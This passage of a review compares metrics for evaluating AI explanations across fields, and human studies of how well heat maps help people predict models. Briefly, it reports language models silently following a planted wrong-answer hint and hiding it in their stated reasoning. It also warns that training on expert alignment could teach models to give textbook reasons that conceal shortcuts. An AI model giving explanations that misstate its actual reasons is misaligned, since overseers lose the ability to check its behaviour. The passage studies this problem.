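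Bommer and colleagues compared explanation methods on five properties, with two metrics for each. Three were faithfulness, robustness (stability under small changes to the input) and complexity (whether the explanation concentrates on few features). Localization measured the share of top-ranked pixels inside a region that scientists expect to matter, here a part of the North Atlantic that cools as the rest of the world warms. Randomization tested whether the explanation changes with the network's parameters or the decade being explained.

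These metrics have different scales, and for some of them low is good. The researchers therefore converted each result into a skill score, which they took from weather forecasting:

skill = (score − score of a random explanation) / (perfect score − score of a random explanation)

A random explanation has a skill of 0 and a perfect one has a skill of 1. If a method scores 0.6 on a metric where random explanations score 0.3 and the maximum is 1, its skill is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43.

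The results showed a trade-off. Methods that estimate each pixel's contribution to the output, such as Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), did better on faithfulness and complexity. LRP passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time. Methods that estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, such as SmoothGrad, did better on randomization. Robustness hardly helped in choosing a method, since every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on the first network.

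Bommer and colleagues recommend weighting properties according to the task. Researchers decide which properties they need, compute the skill scores, and then choose a method. For their own task, the team wanted explanations that were robust, concise, faithful and responsive to the network's parameters. They chose a version of LRP, although it was relatively weak on responsiveness to the parameters. They gave no numerical weights, so another climate scientist could reasonably look at the same scores and choose SmoothGrad, which Bommer and colleagues also suggest using.

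Two of the ten metrics suited the data badly. On an entropy-based complexity metric, the explanations looked almost as scattered as random ones, which the researchers attribute to the natural variability of climate data. Another metric compares the explanation of the predicted class with that of a different class, and gives a higher score the more they differ. This makes sense for distinct classes such as cats and lorries, but consecutive decades have similar temperature maps, so similar explanations may be correct. The problem arises because the classes are steps along a continuous scale, and it would also arise with a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The right metric here depends on the type of task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim would expect, rather than on anything peculiar to climate science.

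The scores also depended on the model. When the researchers switched to a convolutional network, one version of LRP fell from the best localization score to the second worst, although the field and the task were the same. A ranking of explanation methods for climate science could therefore be wrong for a different network.

### Network intrusion detection

Security analysts use intrusion detection systems to find attacks in network traffic. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, complain that existing metrics ignore whether an explanation's content is meaningful to these analysts. They compare E, the k highest-ranked features in an explanation, with F, the features that security knowledge links to the attack:

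Feature alignment precision = |E ∩ F| / |E|

Feature alignment recall = |E ∩ F| / |F|

Feature alignment F1 = 2 · |E ∩ F| / (|E| + |F|)

The sets F are derived from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defences. The set for denial-of-service attacks has ten features. If an explanation's top five features include three of them, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/10 and F1 is 6/15, or 0.4.

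They then used SHAP to explain three detectors trained on a standard dataset, and averaged the scores over the types of attack.

| Detector | Precision, top 5 | Recall, top 5 | F1, top 5 | Precision, top 40 | Recall, top 40 | F1, top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Deep neural network | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| CNN-BiLSTM (a hybrid network) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

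The deep network has the best F1 when k is 5, and the hybrid network has the best when k is 40. An analyst sorting through hundreds of alerts may read five features, while one investigating a serious breach might read forty, so k should depend on how much time the analyst has.

Alquliti and colleagues present these metrics as new, but the precision formula is the same as one of the localization metrics that Bommer and colleagues applied to the North Atlantic, with traffic features in place of pixels and the attack's feature set in place of the region. Applying the formula to cybersecurity changes what counts as a correct answer but not the formula itself, so this is a change of settings.

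The answer key is also the weakest part. The set F was empty for two types of attack, so calculating recall would require dividing by zero, and the researchers report it as zero. They suggest revising the sets when scores stay low, but the detector or SHAP could also be the cause, and the metric can't be used to tell which. It measures expert alignment, which is how far an explanation's content matches the reasons that experts accept, so it belongs with measures of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The study included no analysts, so it did not test whether better-aligned explanations help them respond to alerts faster.

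### Medical images

Radiology has used answer keys drawn by experts for longer than any other field. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, then used two metrics to compare the outlines with heat maps from seven explanation methods. Intersection over union is the area inside both the outline and the highlighted region, divided by the area inside either. The hit rate is how often the heat map's strongest pixel falls inside the outline. In one example, a heat map for fluid around the lung had an intersection over union of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

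A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays, which gave the study a human standard. Grad-CAM, generally the best of the seven methods, did worse than this group by an average of 26.6% on overlap and 29.4% on hit rate. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. The metrics gave different results for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better than the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly better.

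Both formulas are general, but the outlines and the human standard are specific to radiology. The standard is valuable because most general metrics have no threshold for a good score. Radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so their agreement with each other is a fairer target than perfect overlap.

Some evidence suggests that overlap reflects what clinicians want. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, the overlap scores for seven radiologists ranged from 0.05 to 0.41 out of 1, and the radiologists complained about "very broad and generic" highlights. The group was small, however, and the heat maps might have accurately described a model that relied on the wrong areas. Saporta and colleagues likewise could not tell whether the model or the explanation method caused misplaced highlights.

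Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show why a heat map's overlap with the tumour should not be the only score in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a brain tumour classifier in two ways, one standard and one with an added objective that rewards heat maps for turning or shifting along with the image. With the added objective, the strongest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%, and the share of the heat map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. On three removal-based tests of faithfulness, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third score stayed at 0.57. These differences are no larger than the variation between the groups of patients, so they do not show a clear change in faithfulness.

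The distinction is especially important for this dataset because earlier research found that parts of these images outside the tumour reveal its type. If the network uses those parts, a faithful heat map will get a low overlap score, like one that highlights the water around a boat.

Medical researchers also have to choose settings for the faithfulness tests. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran the deletion test on a breast MRI classifier with several ways of removing parts of the image. When they painted the removed parts black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random ranking scored 0.355 (lower is better), so the test could barely distinguish them. The classifier is a transformer, a type of network that calculates how much weight to give each part of its input when processing the others. When the researchers excluded the removed parts from this calculation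 instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512.

They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the removal strategy, but their figures suggest that the strategy mainly determined whether the test could detect anything. The same two methods led under every strategy, and the differences between those two were within the margin of error. The better strategy comes from the network's design, so it would apply just as well to a transformer that classifies street scenes.

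### Credit

American lenders' duty to explain refusals comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency for consumer finance. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, confirms that the duty applies whatever technology the lender uses, and collects the requirements:

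- The reasons must be specific. It is not enough that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.
- They must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually used. Ticking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The official example is the age of a car.
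- The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

These rules put faithfulness above plausibility. If the age of the car was a principal reason, the letter has to include it, even though applicants might rate the letter as unconvincing and an expert's list of sensible reasons might leave it out. The CFPB says the duty is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake, but the rules don't require advice that the applicant can follow. A counterfactual explanation that mentions one easy change might be more useful to the applicant, but it would break the rules if it omitted a principal reason.

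A bank could check its letters with precision and recall, using the model's actual principal factors as the answer key. Full precision would mean that a letter contains no false reasons, and full recall would mean that it omits no principal ones. However, the usual averaging would hide failures. If 950 of 1,000 letters are complete and 50 omit one of four principal reasons, average recall is 0.9875, even though 50 people have not received all the reasons the law entitles them to. The bank therefore needs to count the letters that fail. It also needs someone to judge whether each reason is specific enough, which none of the general formulas measures. Of the four fields, credit comes closest to needing a new metric.

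Building the answer key is hard when two factors raise the risk only in combination, like the short credit history and high card balances in the earlier example. The CFPB adds that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The circular does not name a test for validating it.

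Even American credit is too broad a domain for one metric. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. The CFPB points out that disclosing these factors does not by itself meet a lender's duty to give the specific reasons for a refusal. The same refusal can therefore require two lists of factors, each with its own standard of correctness. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), a later circular on the sample forms, is now archived on the agency's website, but the duties come from the laws and Regulation B.

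### Comparison and cherry-picking

If every field has its own metrics, nobody can compare results between fields, and authors can pick whichever metric makes their method look best. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 papers and found no unified standard for evaluating explanations. They conclude that the choice of metric reflects "the researchers' own reasoning on what seems purposeful". This is evidence that authors are free to cherry-pick, though not that they do. The choice can change which method looks better. Someone promoting the hybrid intrusion detector would report the result for the top 40 features, someone promoting the deep network would report the result for the top five, and a reader who saw only one of these would not know that the other reverses the ranking.

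General metrics leave researchers much of the same freedom as local ones. For example, a researcher can choose the replacement value in a deletion test to favour a particular method. The problem with both kinds of metric is choices that researchers make after seeing the results, or do not report. Bommer and colleagues' procedure helps because researchers choose the required properties before computing any scores, but outsiders can only rely on this if the researchers publish their choice in advance. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting every property separately, including any disagreement between metrics, instead of combining them into one favourable conclusion. That would make a selective choice easier to notice.

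Doshi-Velez and Kim take a different approach to comparison, asking researchers to describe their work in common terms, such as how much time and expertise the user has and how many pieces of information the explanation contains. Researchers who study security alerts and those who study bedside warnings could then learn from each other's results, because both study quick decisions about single cases, even if their answer keys have nothing in common.

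Even then, no one could compare a skill score of 0.6 in climate science with an F1 of 0.23 in intrusion detection. A hospital choosing between two explanation methods for one task doesn't need that kind of comparison, but a researcher who claims that a method works in every field still needs general metrics as a common measure.

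## Can one general metric be fitted to each field?

A metric could use the same formula in every field and compare explanations against a standard set by that field's experts. A team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania has built two metrics this way. One scores groups of input features, such as regions of an image, and the other scores explanations written in prose.

### A formula with a slot

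A feature attribution is only as easy to understand as the features it scores. Surgeons think about the gallbladder and the liver, not about single pixels, so an attribution over pixels may tell them little even if it is faithful. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, therefore evaluate groups of low-level features, where a low-level feature is a pixel, a word or a moment in a time series. For an input x with d of these features, they calculate:

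Feature alignment of i = average of ExpertAlign(g, x) over the groups g that contain i, or 0 if no group does

FIX score = (1 / d) · Σᵢ (feature alignment of i)

ExpertAlign is the slot. It rates one group from 0 to 1, and each field decides how.

Suppose an image has four pixels. Group A contains pixels 1 and 2 and has an alignment of 0.8, and group B contains pixels 2 and 3 and has an alignment of 0.4. Pixel 1 gets 0.8, pixel 2 gets the average of the two, 0.6, pixel 3 gets 0.4, and pixel 4, which is in neither group, gets 0. The FIX score is therefore 1.8 / 4 = 0.45. A well-aligned group that covered pixel 4 would raise the score, so the formula rewards covering the whole input. Repeating a group can't raise a score that is already perfect.

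Experts can fill the slot by writing a scoring function. Cosmologists use maps of how matter is spread across the sky to estimate properties of the early universe. In these maps they look for voids, which are large areas with little matter, and clusters, which are dense spots. A useful group should contain one or the other, so the function is:

ExpertAlign = purity × share of the group's pixels that are void or cluster

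Purity is 1 when those pixels are all of one kind, and it falls as the two kinds mix. In one group that Jin and colleagues show, 86.3% of the pixels were void and 0.8% were cluster. Its purity is about 0.96, so its alignment is 0.96 × 0.871, or about 0.84. Researchers can use the function to score as many maps as they like because nobody has to annotate them.

The other option is to compare groups with expert annotations. For keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, Jin and colleagues used 1,015 images in which surgeons had marked the organs. ExpertAlign is then the intersection over union between a group and the marked region it fits best. Saporta and colleagues used the same overlap score on X-rays. If the gallbladder covers 100 pixels, and a group contains 80 of them plus 20 pixels of liver, the alignment is 80 / 120, or 0.67. Annotating takes more of the experts' time, but they don't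 have to turn their knowledge into a formula.

### How existing methods scored

Jin and colleagues tested standard grouping methods on six tasks, along with random groups and a single group containing the whole input.

| Task | Whole input as one group | Random groups | Best method that divides the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.36 (a large image segmentation model) |
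| Chest X-rays | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.34 (merging similar neighbouring pixels) |
| Maps of matter | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 (dividing the map like a landscape into basins) |
| Supernovae | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 (clustering) |
| Politeness | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 (single words) |
| Emotion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 (single words) |

They conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. But some of these results show problems with the metric as much as with the methods. In surgery, the best result came from treating the whole image as one group. Its score equals the share of the image covered by the largest marked region, which averaged 46%, so it beat every real method without separating any organs. On the maps of matter, random groups did about as well as the best method. The score for the whole map as one group implies that at least 55% of the average map counts as void or cluster, so almost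 any small group of pixels will score about that much.

Fields that share a formula can follow the same procedure, but, as Jin and colleagues warn, scores from different tasks are not comparable. The score of 0.56 for maps of matter is higher than the 0.34 for chest X-rays, but the order reverses if we rescale both with the skill score from the climate study, which gives random explanations 0 and perfect ones 1. The maps then get about 0.02 and the X-rays about 0.31.

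The FIX score is also calculated without the model, since ExpertAlign depends only on the group and the input. Several of the methods in the table even divide up an image without using the model that makes the prediction. A high FIX score therefore means that experts would recognise the parts, but it doesn't show whether the model used them.

### From pixels to prose

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, extend the idea to explanations that language models write alongside their answers. They fill the slot with criteria in plain language, between 6 and 19 for each of seven tasks. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that an age of 65 or over makes rapid progression more likely. A language model then scores each explanation in four steps:

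1. It splits the explanation into claims that each contain one fact, and merges restatements so that repetition earns nothing.
2. It filters out claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. These claims score 0 but still count in the total. On average, about 77% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it collects the related claims into a group and rates how well the group matches the criterion: 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none.
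4. It gives each claim the highest rating among its groups, or 0 if it has no group, and averages over all the claims.

The third step exists because experts objected to an earlier version that rated claims one at a time. For example, a common test for sepsis, called SIRS, requires at least two signs from a list that includes fever and a fast heartbeat. Neither sign is enough alone, but a doctor who reads both would consider the test met.

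Here is an invented explanation of a prediction that a patient is at high risk of sepsis:

| Claim | What happens to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 39.1 °C | Meets the SIRS criterion together with the next claim | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118 | Meets the SIRS criterion together with the previous claim | 1 |
| The patient's advanced age is a risk factor | Partly matches the age criterion, because it gives no age | 0.5 |
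| The patient has taken paracetamol | In the record, but matches no criterion | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | Not in the record, so the filter removes it | 0 |

The score is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The heart rate might also partly match a criterion about heart rate relative to blood pressure, which would give a score of 0.5 for that match. Because we take the maximum, this weaker match doesn't reduce the heart rate's score of 1.

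If the language model had left out the last two claims, the score would have been 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. With only the first two claims, it would have been 1. T-FIX measures precision, the share of an explanation's content that experts would accept, and does not penalise omissions. FIX penalises omissions because it divides by the number of input features rather than the number of claims. For a doctor, an explanation that omits a dangerously low blood pressure could be worse than one that adds a harmless remark about paracetamol.

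### Who wrote the criteria?

Havaldar and colleagues had a language model search the literature and draft each list of criteria to save experts' time. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and refined others. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

This could mean that the drafts were good. The criteria mostly come from published research, and several of the medical ones are standard clinical scores. But it could also mean that the drafts anchored the experts, who might have produced a different list without them. Anchoring would probably affect omissions most, because noticing what is missing from a list requires thinking of it unprompted, which is harder than spotting a false statement.

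The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because no experts wrote a list without seeing a draft. A simple test would be to have a second group write a list without seeing one, then score the same AI explanations with both lists. If the rankings matched, anchoring would matter little in practice.

Some problems surfaced only when the experts saw the criteria in use. Surgeons pointed out that a lymph node on their list of landmarks is not visible in every case. Sepsis experts objected that the explanations treated risk factors as diagnostic criteria, although the approved list itself starts with a risk factor, age. Havaldar and colleagues describe expert vetting as optional for researchers who want to add a new field. Without it, the score would measure agreement with a language model's summary of the field.

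### Checking the pipeline

Havaldar and colleagues checked the steps by hand on 35 explanations (five per task) containing 295 claims. Two annotators marked each output as accurate (1), partly accurate (0.5) or wrong (0).

| Step | Average accuracy | Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Filtering and grouping | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Rating the match | 0.92 | 0.41 |

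Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so the annotators agreed only moderately on the two steps that require the most judgement. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the marks are the same, which may partly explain the moderate agreement. A bigger limitation is that the annotators co-wrote the study and were marking their own system. They were doctoral students in machine learning, and the experts had taught them how to judge the explanations.

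The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task in interviews and agreed with most of the ratings, but Havaldar and colleagues don't report an agreement rate. Agreement was highest in physics and psychology, while the instructions for medicine needed further changes.

The interviews are more useful for showing where the ratings go wrong. The language model handled explicit signs well, such as "thank you" as a mark of politeness, but it was often too generous when the meaning depended on context. For instance, it gave full marks to a claim that "we" conveyed solidarity, but the experts called this a partial match because "we" referred to an institution. It also gave full marks to an astrophysics claim that a fading light confirmed a type Ia supernova, one kind of exploding star. The experts preferred a partial rating because many short-lived events in the sky fade in the same way.

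The choice of language model as evaluator can matter too. One evaluator ranked GPT-5.2 Pro's explanations of the surgical images first of six, and another ranked them last.

### Results for six models

In a revised version of the study, Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on 100 examples per task. These are the scores when they simply asked each model to explain its answer:

| Model | Maps of matter | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion | Gallbladder surgery | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
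|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

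No model led on every task, and asking models to reason step by step or question themselves did not consistently help. Havaldar and colleagues attribute the low medical scores to the difficulty of clinical reasoning, but the criteria may also contribute. The emotion list has 18 criteria, including whether the tone is pleasant, which many claims about a comment will match, while the sepsis list has nine, most with numerical thresholds.

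The sepsis criteria also describe only danger signs, although the study labeled half of the 100 patients as not at high risk. A good reason for predicting low risk, such as a normal temperature, contradicts a criterion, which counts as no match under the instructions. Similarly, in surgery, the claim that scar tissue hid an important landmark got 0, though a surgeon could reasonably give this as a reason not to cut.

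Explanations that aligned well with expert criteria did not reliably come with correct answers. GPT-5 mini had the highest alignment on supernovae, 0.89, but chose the correct class out of 14 only 19% of the time. Across the tasks, most correlations between alignment and accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. With 100 examples, the chance of detecting a true correlation was 86% if it was 0.3 but only 52% if it was 0.2, so a weak relationship may exist. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites a similar result from ExpertLongBench, a test of long expert documents, in which coverage of the experts' checklist was only weakly related to accuracy.

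Havaldar and colleagues take this as evidence that expert alignment is a separate quality from accuracy. That seems right, since a claim about how quickly a star brightened can match a criterion whichever class the model picks. But if the criteria are good reasons, a model that used them should be right more often. Perhaps the models wrote down expert reasons without relying on them, or perhaps the labels don't fit the criteria. In the cardiac task, for example, the criteria concern cardiac arrest, but a positive label means only that at least three vital signs were abnormal.

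### A faithful explanation with a low score

Jin and colleagues mention a shortcut that a model could learn from comments on Reddit. The word "puppy" may be more common in joyful comments, so the model treats it as a sign of joy, although people also write angry or sad comments about puppies. Suppose that such a model reads "So happy our puppy is home!!" and correctly labels it as joy, and that we have two explanations:

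- "The comment mentions a puppy. Comments about puppies are usually joyful."
- "The comment contains the word 'happy'. The two exclamation marks show strong feeling."

The first explanation is faithful, but it should score 0 because its first claim matches none of the emotion criteria and its second is not in the comment. The second explanation should score 1 even though it misdescribes this model, since its claims match the criteria for emotion words and expressive punctuation.

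The filter in step 2 is meant to keep claims that help explain the prediction, but it doesn't solve this problem. The evaluator sees only the comment, the label and the claim, and from those, "happy" looks like a good reason for the label "joy". To find the shortcut, someone has to change the input and run the model again. If "So happy our sofa is home!!" gets a different label, the model was relying on the puppy. Jiang and colleagues note more generally that checklists "verify what is stated, not why it was stated", so testing faithfulness requires an intervention.

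The same thing happens with real models. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave three commercial language models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint naming a wrong answer. The models chose that answer in 74 to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so about half the time. Mentioning the hint would have made an explanation more faithful, but no list of clinical criteria includes a hint in the question as a reason for an answer.

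In another test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the passage of the question that each reasoning step was based on, one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This suggests that many of the stated steps were not individually necessary, but the evidence is weaker because the rest of the question may have contained enough information to reach the same answer.

Expert criteria can also reward a shortcut. One sepsis criterion is that doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures within the first two hours. The study's definition of sepsis also includes antibiotics or a blood culture, so a model could do well by detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection. An explanation that gave this as the reason would get a full score, but the model would be of little use for warning doctors about infections they don't yet suspect.

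A high score shows that an explanation contains reasons that experts recognise, which makes it easier for them to check, but not that the model used those reasons. A low score is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be poor, the criteria may be incomplete, or the explanation may accurately describe a model that relies on something experts would reject. A low-scoring explanation might even describe a discovery, since the criteria can't include relationships that nobody knows yet. Havaldar and colleagues chose the maps of matter partly because cosmologists hope to learn new relationships from them.

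For these reasons, developers should be careful about using expert alignment as a training target, which Havaldar and colleagues suggest as future work. Training on this score alone would penalise a model for disclosing a shortcut and reward it for giving textbook reasons instead. The shortcut would remain, and the people checking the explanations would lose their best chance of noticing it.

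## Do automatic scores predict what people understand?

Researchers who report a high automatic score usually imply that the explanation will help someone. To check this, they can score a set of explanations with a metric, show the same explanations to people, and see whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. Few studies have done this, and the early ones used photographs.

### Heat maps and photographs

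Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to check the work of an image classifier. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was right. Most also saw an explanation, either a heat map or three similar photographs from the training data. The researchers compared participants' accuracy on each photograph with three metrics of how well the heat map overlapped a box that people had drawn around the object. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for the heat-map method Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a second heat-map method on ImageNet, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

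This evidence against automatic metrics is weaker than it looks. Overlap with a human-drawn box doesn't measure faithfulness, and people can succeed at checking labels without understanding the model. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated their correlations using only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes". The correlations therefore can't show whether better heat maps help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

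Participants could also recognise many objects without help. On the full set of ImageNet photographs, which included many wrong labels, they were right 72.4% of the time with no explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 72.1% with a heat map that marked the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. They did best with the three similar photographs, at 76.1%, although these lowered accuracy on the dog breeds. Overlap metrics can't score explanations that have no heat map, so a team that relied on them would have missed the most helpful explanation for ImageNet.

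Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested understanding more directly, with a form of forward simulation. Participants studied five images along with the model's predictions and heat maps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images, and they did this three times. The researchers hid the heat maps during the tests, so that nobody could read the answer off the explanation. They gave each method a utility score, combined over the three sessions:

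Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

They gathered data from 1,150 people and, after screening, analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. The first model told wolves from huskies largely by the background, such as snow or grass. The second identified plant families from leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox. These are the results for four of the six methods, and for a control heat map that had nothing to do with the model:

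| Heat map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM made participants 34% more accurate on wolves and huskies, but no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues then compared utility with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion test. They found at most a weak relationship, and possibly a negative one, since some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

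Comparing whole methods can't show why this happened. Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs and Integrated Gradients produces scattered specks, so their heat maps differ in readability as well as faithfulness. If the less faithful heat map is also easier to read, the two effects may cancel out. There are also only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

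Colin and colleagues looked for other explanations of their results and found that, on wolves and huskies, the simplest heat maps (those that compressed into the smallest files) tended to be the most useful. Complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes, where the heat maps were no more complex than elsewhere. Their main hypothesis is that a heat map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a participant still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters, and even a perfectly faithful heat map would have this problem. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But much of this pattern comes from differences between only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

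Later comparisons of whole methods have the same weakness. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heat-map methods using metrics, people's opinions and tests of what people could do. The best method depended on the kind of evaluation.

### Changing only the correctness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by constructing the explanations themselves. Each of their 200 participants saw a series of jagged curves of 200 points each. In every curve, one stretch of 30 points contained either a peak, which made the curve Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The rest of the curve moved at random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the important one without help. A heat map highlighted part of the curve, and participants predicted how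 "the AI" would classify it. There was no real AI, and the researchers classified every curve by the peak-or-valley rule, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight.

To make worse explanations, they slid the highlighted stretch sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. The heat maps otherwise looked the same, and each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 more without it. Unlike Colin and colleagues, the researchers left the heat map visible during the test. It showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the answer.

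| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Participants were significantly less accurate at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly less accurate at 70% than at 85%. All three differences would remain significant after a simple correction for the five planned comparisons. Since only the position of the highlight varied, this is good evidence that correctness affects how well people can predict a model.

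The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 0.066, or about 1.3 extra errors in 20 curves, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. Baer and colleagues had chosen a loss of 0.10, or two extra errors, as their margin for a meaningful difference, and they could not rule out either a loss that large or no loss. They consider a gap of 15 percentage points plausible between real explanation methods, so this comparison probably matters most to developers. If the true loss is 0.066, a study would need roughly 125 people at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

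When the explanation's correctness dropped from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by only 0.019, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 0.10. They interpret the pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference. However, the results also fit a steady decline that stops at chance. Accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% (0.066) and from 85% to 70% (0.081). By 70%, it was only 0.044 above chance, so it had little room to fall further, and a loss of 0.10 would have put the group below chance. Under either interpretation, most of the benefit was gone at 70% correctness, when the highlight was only about nine points out of place on a curve of 200.

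### Two groups behind one average

With fully correct explanations, few participants scored near the mean of 0.690. Twenty-three of the 51 classified at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and many of the others were close to chance. Some people still scored highly at 85% correctness, but at 70% and 55% nobody classified more than 15 correctly. Lower correctness reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

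Even with a perfect explanation, more than half the participants did not understand a very simple rule. Baer and colleagues don't know why, but six people in this group described only the coloured areas when asked what pattern the AI used. They may have paid little attention to the curve underneath.

Some people predicted the AI well without describing its rule correctly. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct explanations, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to match the highlighted shape to a class without forming an accurate idea of the rule, and others may have been unable to put what they knew into words. With the same explanations, 12 of the 14 people who described the rule correctly also predicted well. When explanations were 85% correct, only eight of 17 did, perhaps because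 a misplaced highlight makes even a known rule hard to apply.

Participants also rated the explanations on five statements, including one about whether they understood how the AI works. At 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood, although their group was barely more accurate than chance. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed. The ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when explanations were fully correct, and mostly near zero otherwise.

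In the two least correct groups, a weak relationship between ratings and accuracy was close to inevitable. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the actual figures were 0.131 and 0.125. Most of the differences between these participants' scores were therefore due to chance, which no rating could predict. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied more, and most of the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy there too.

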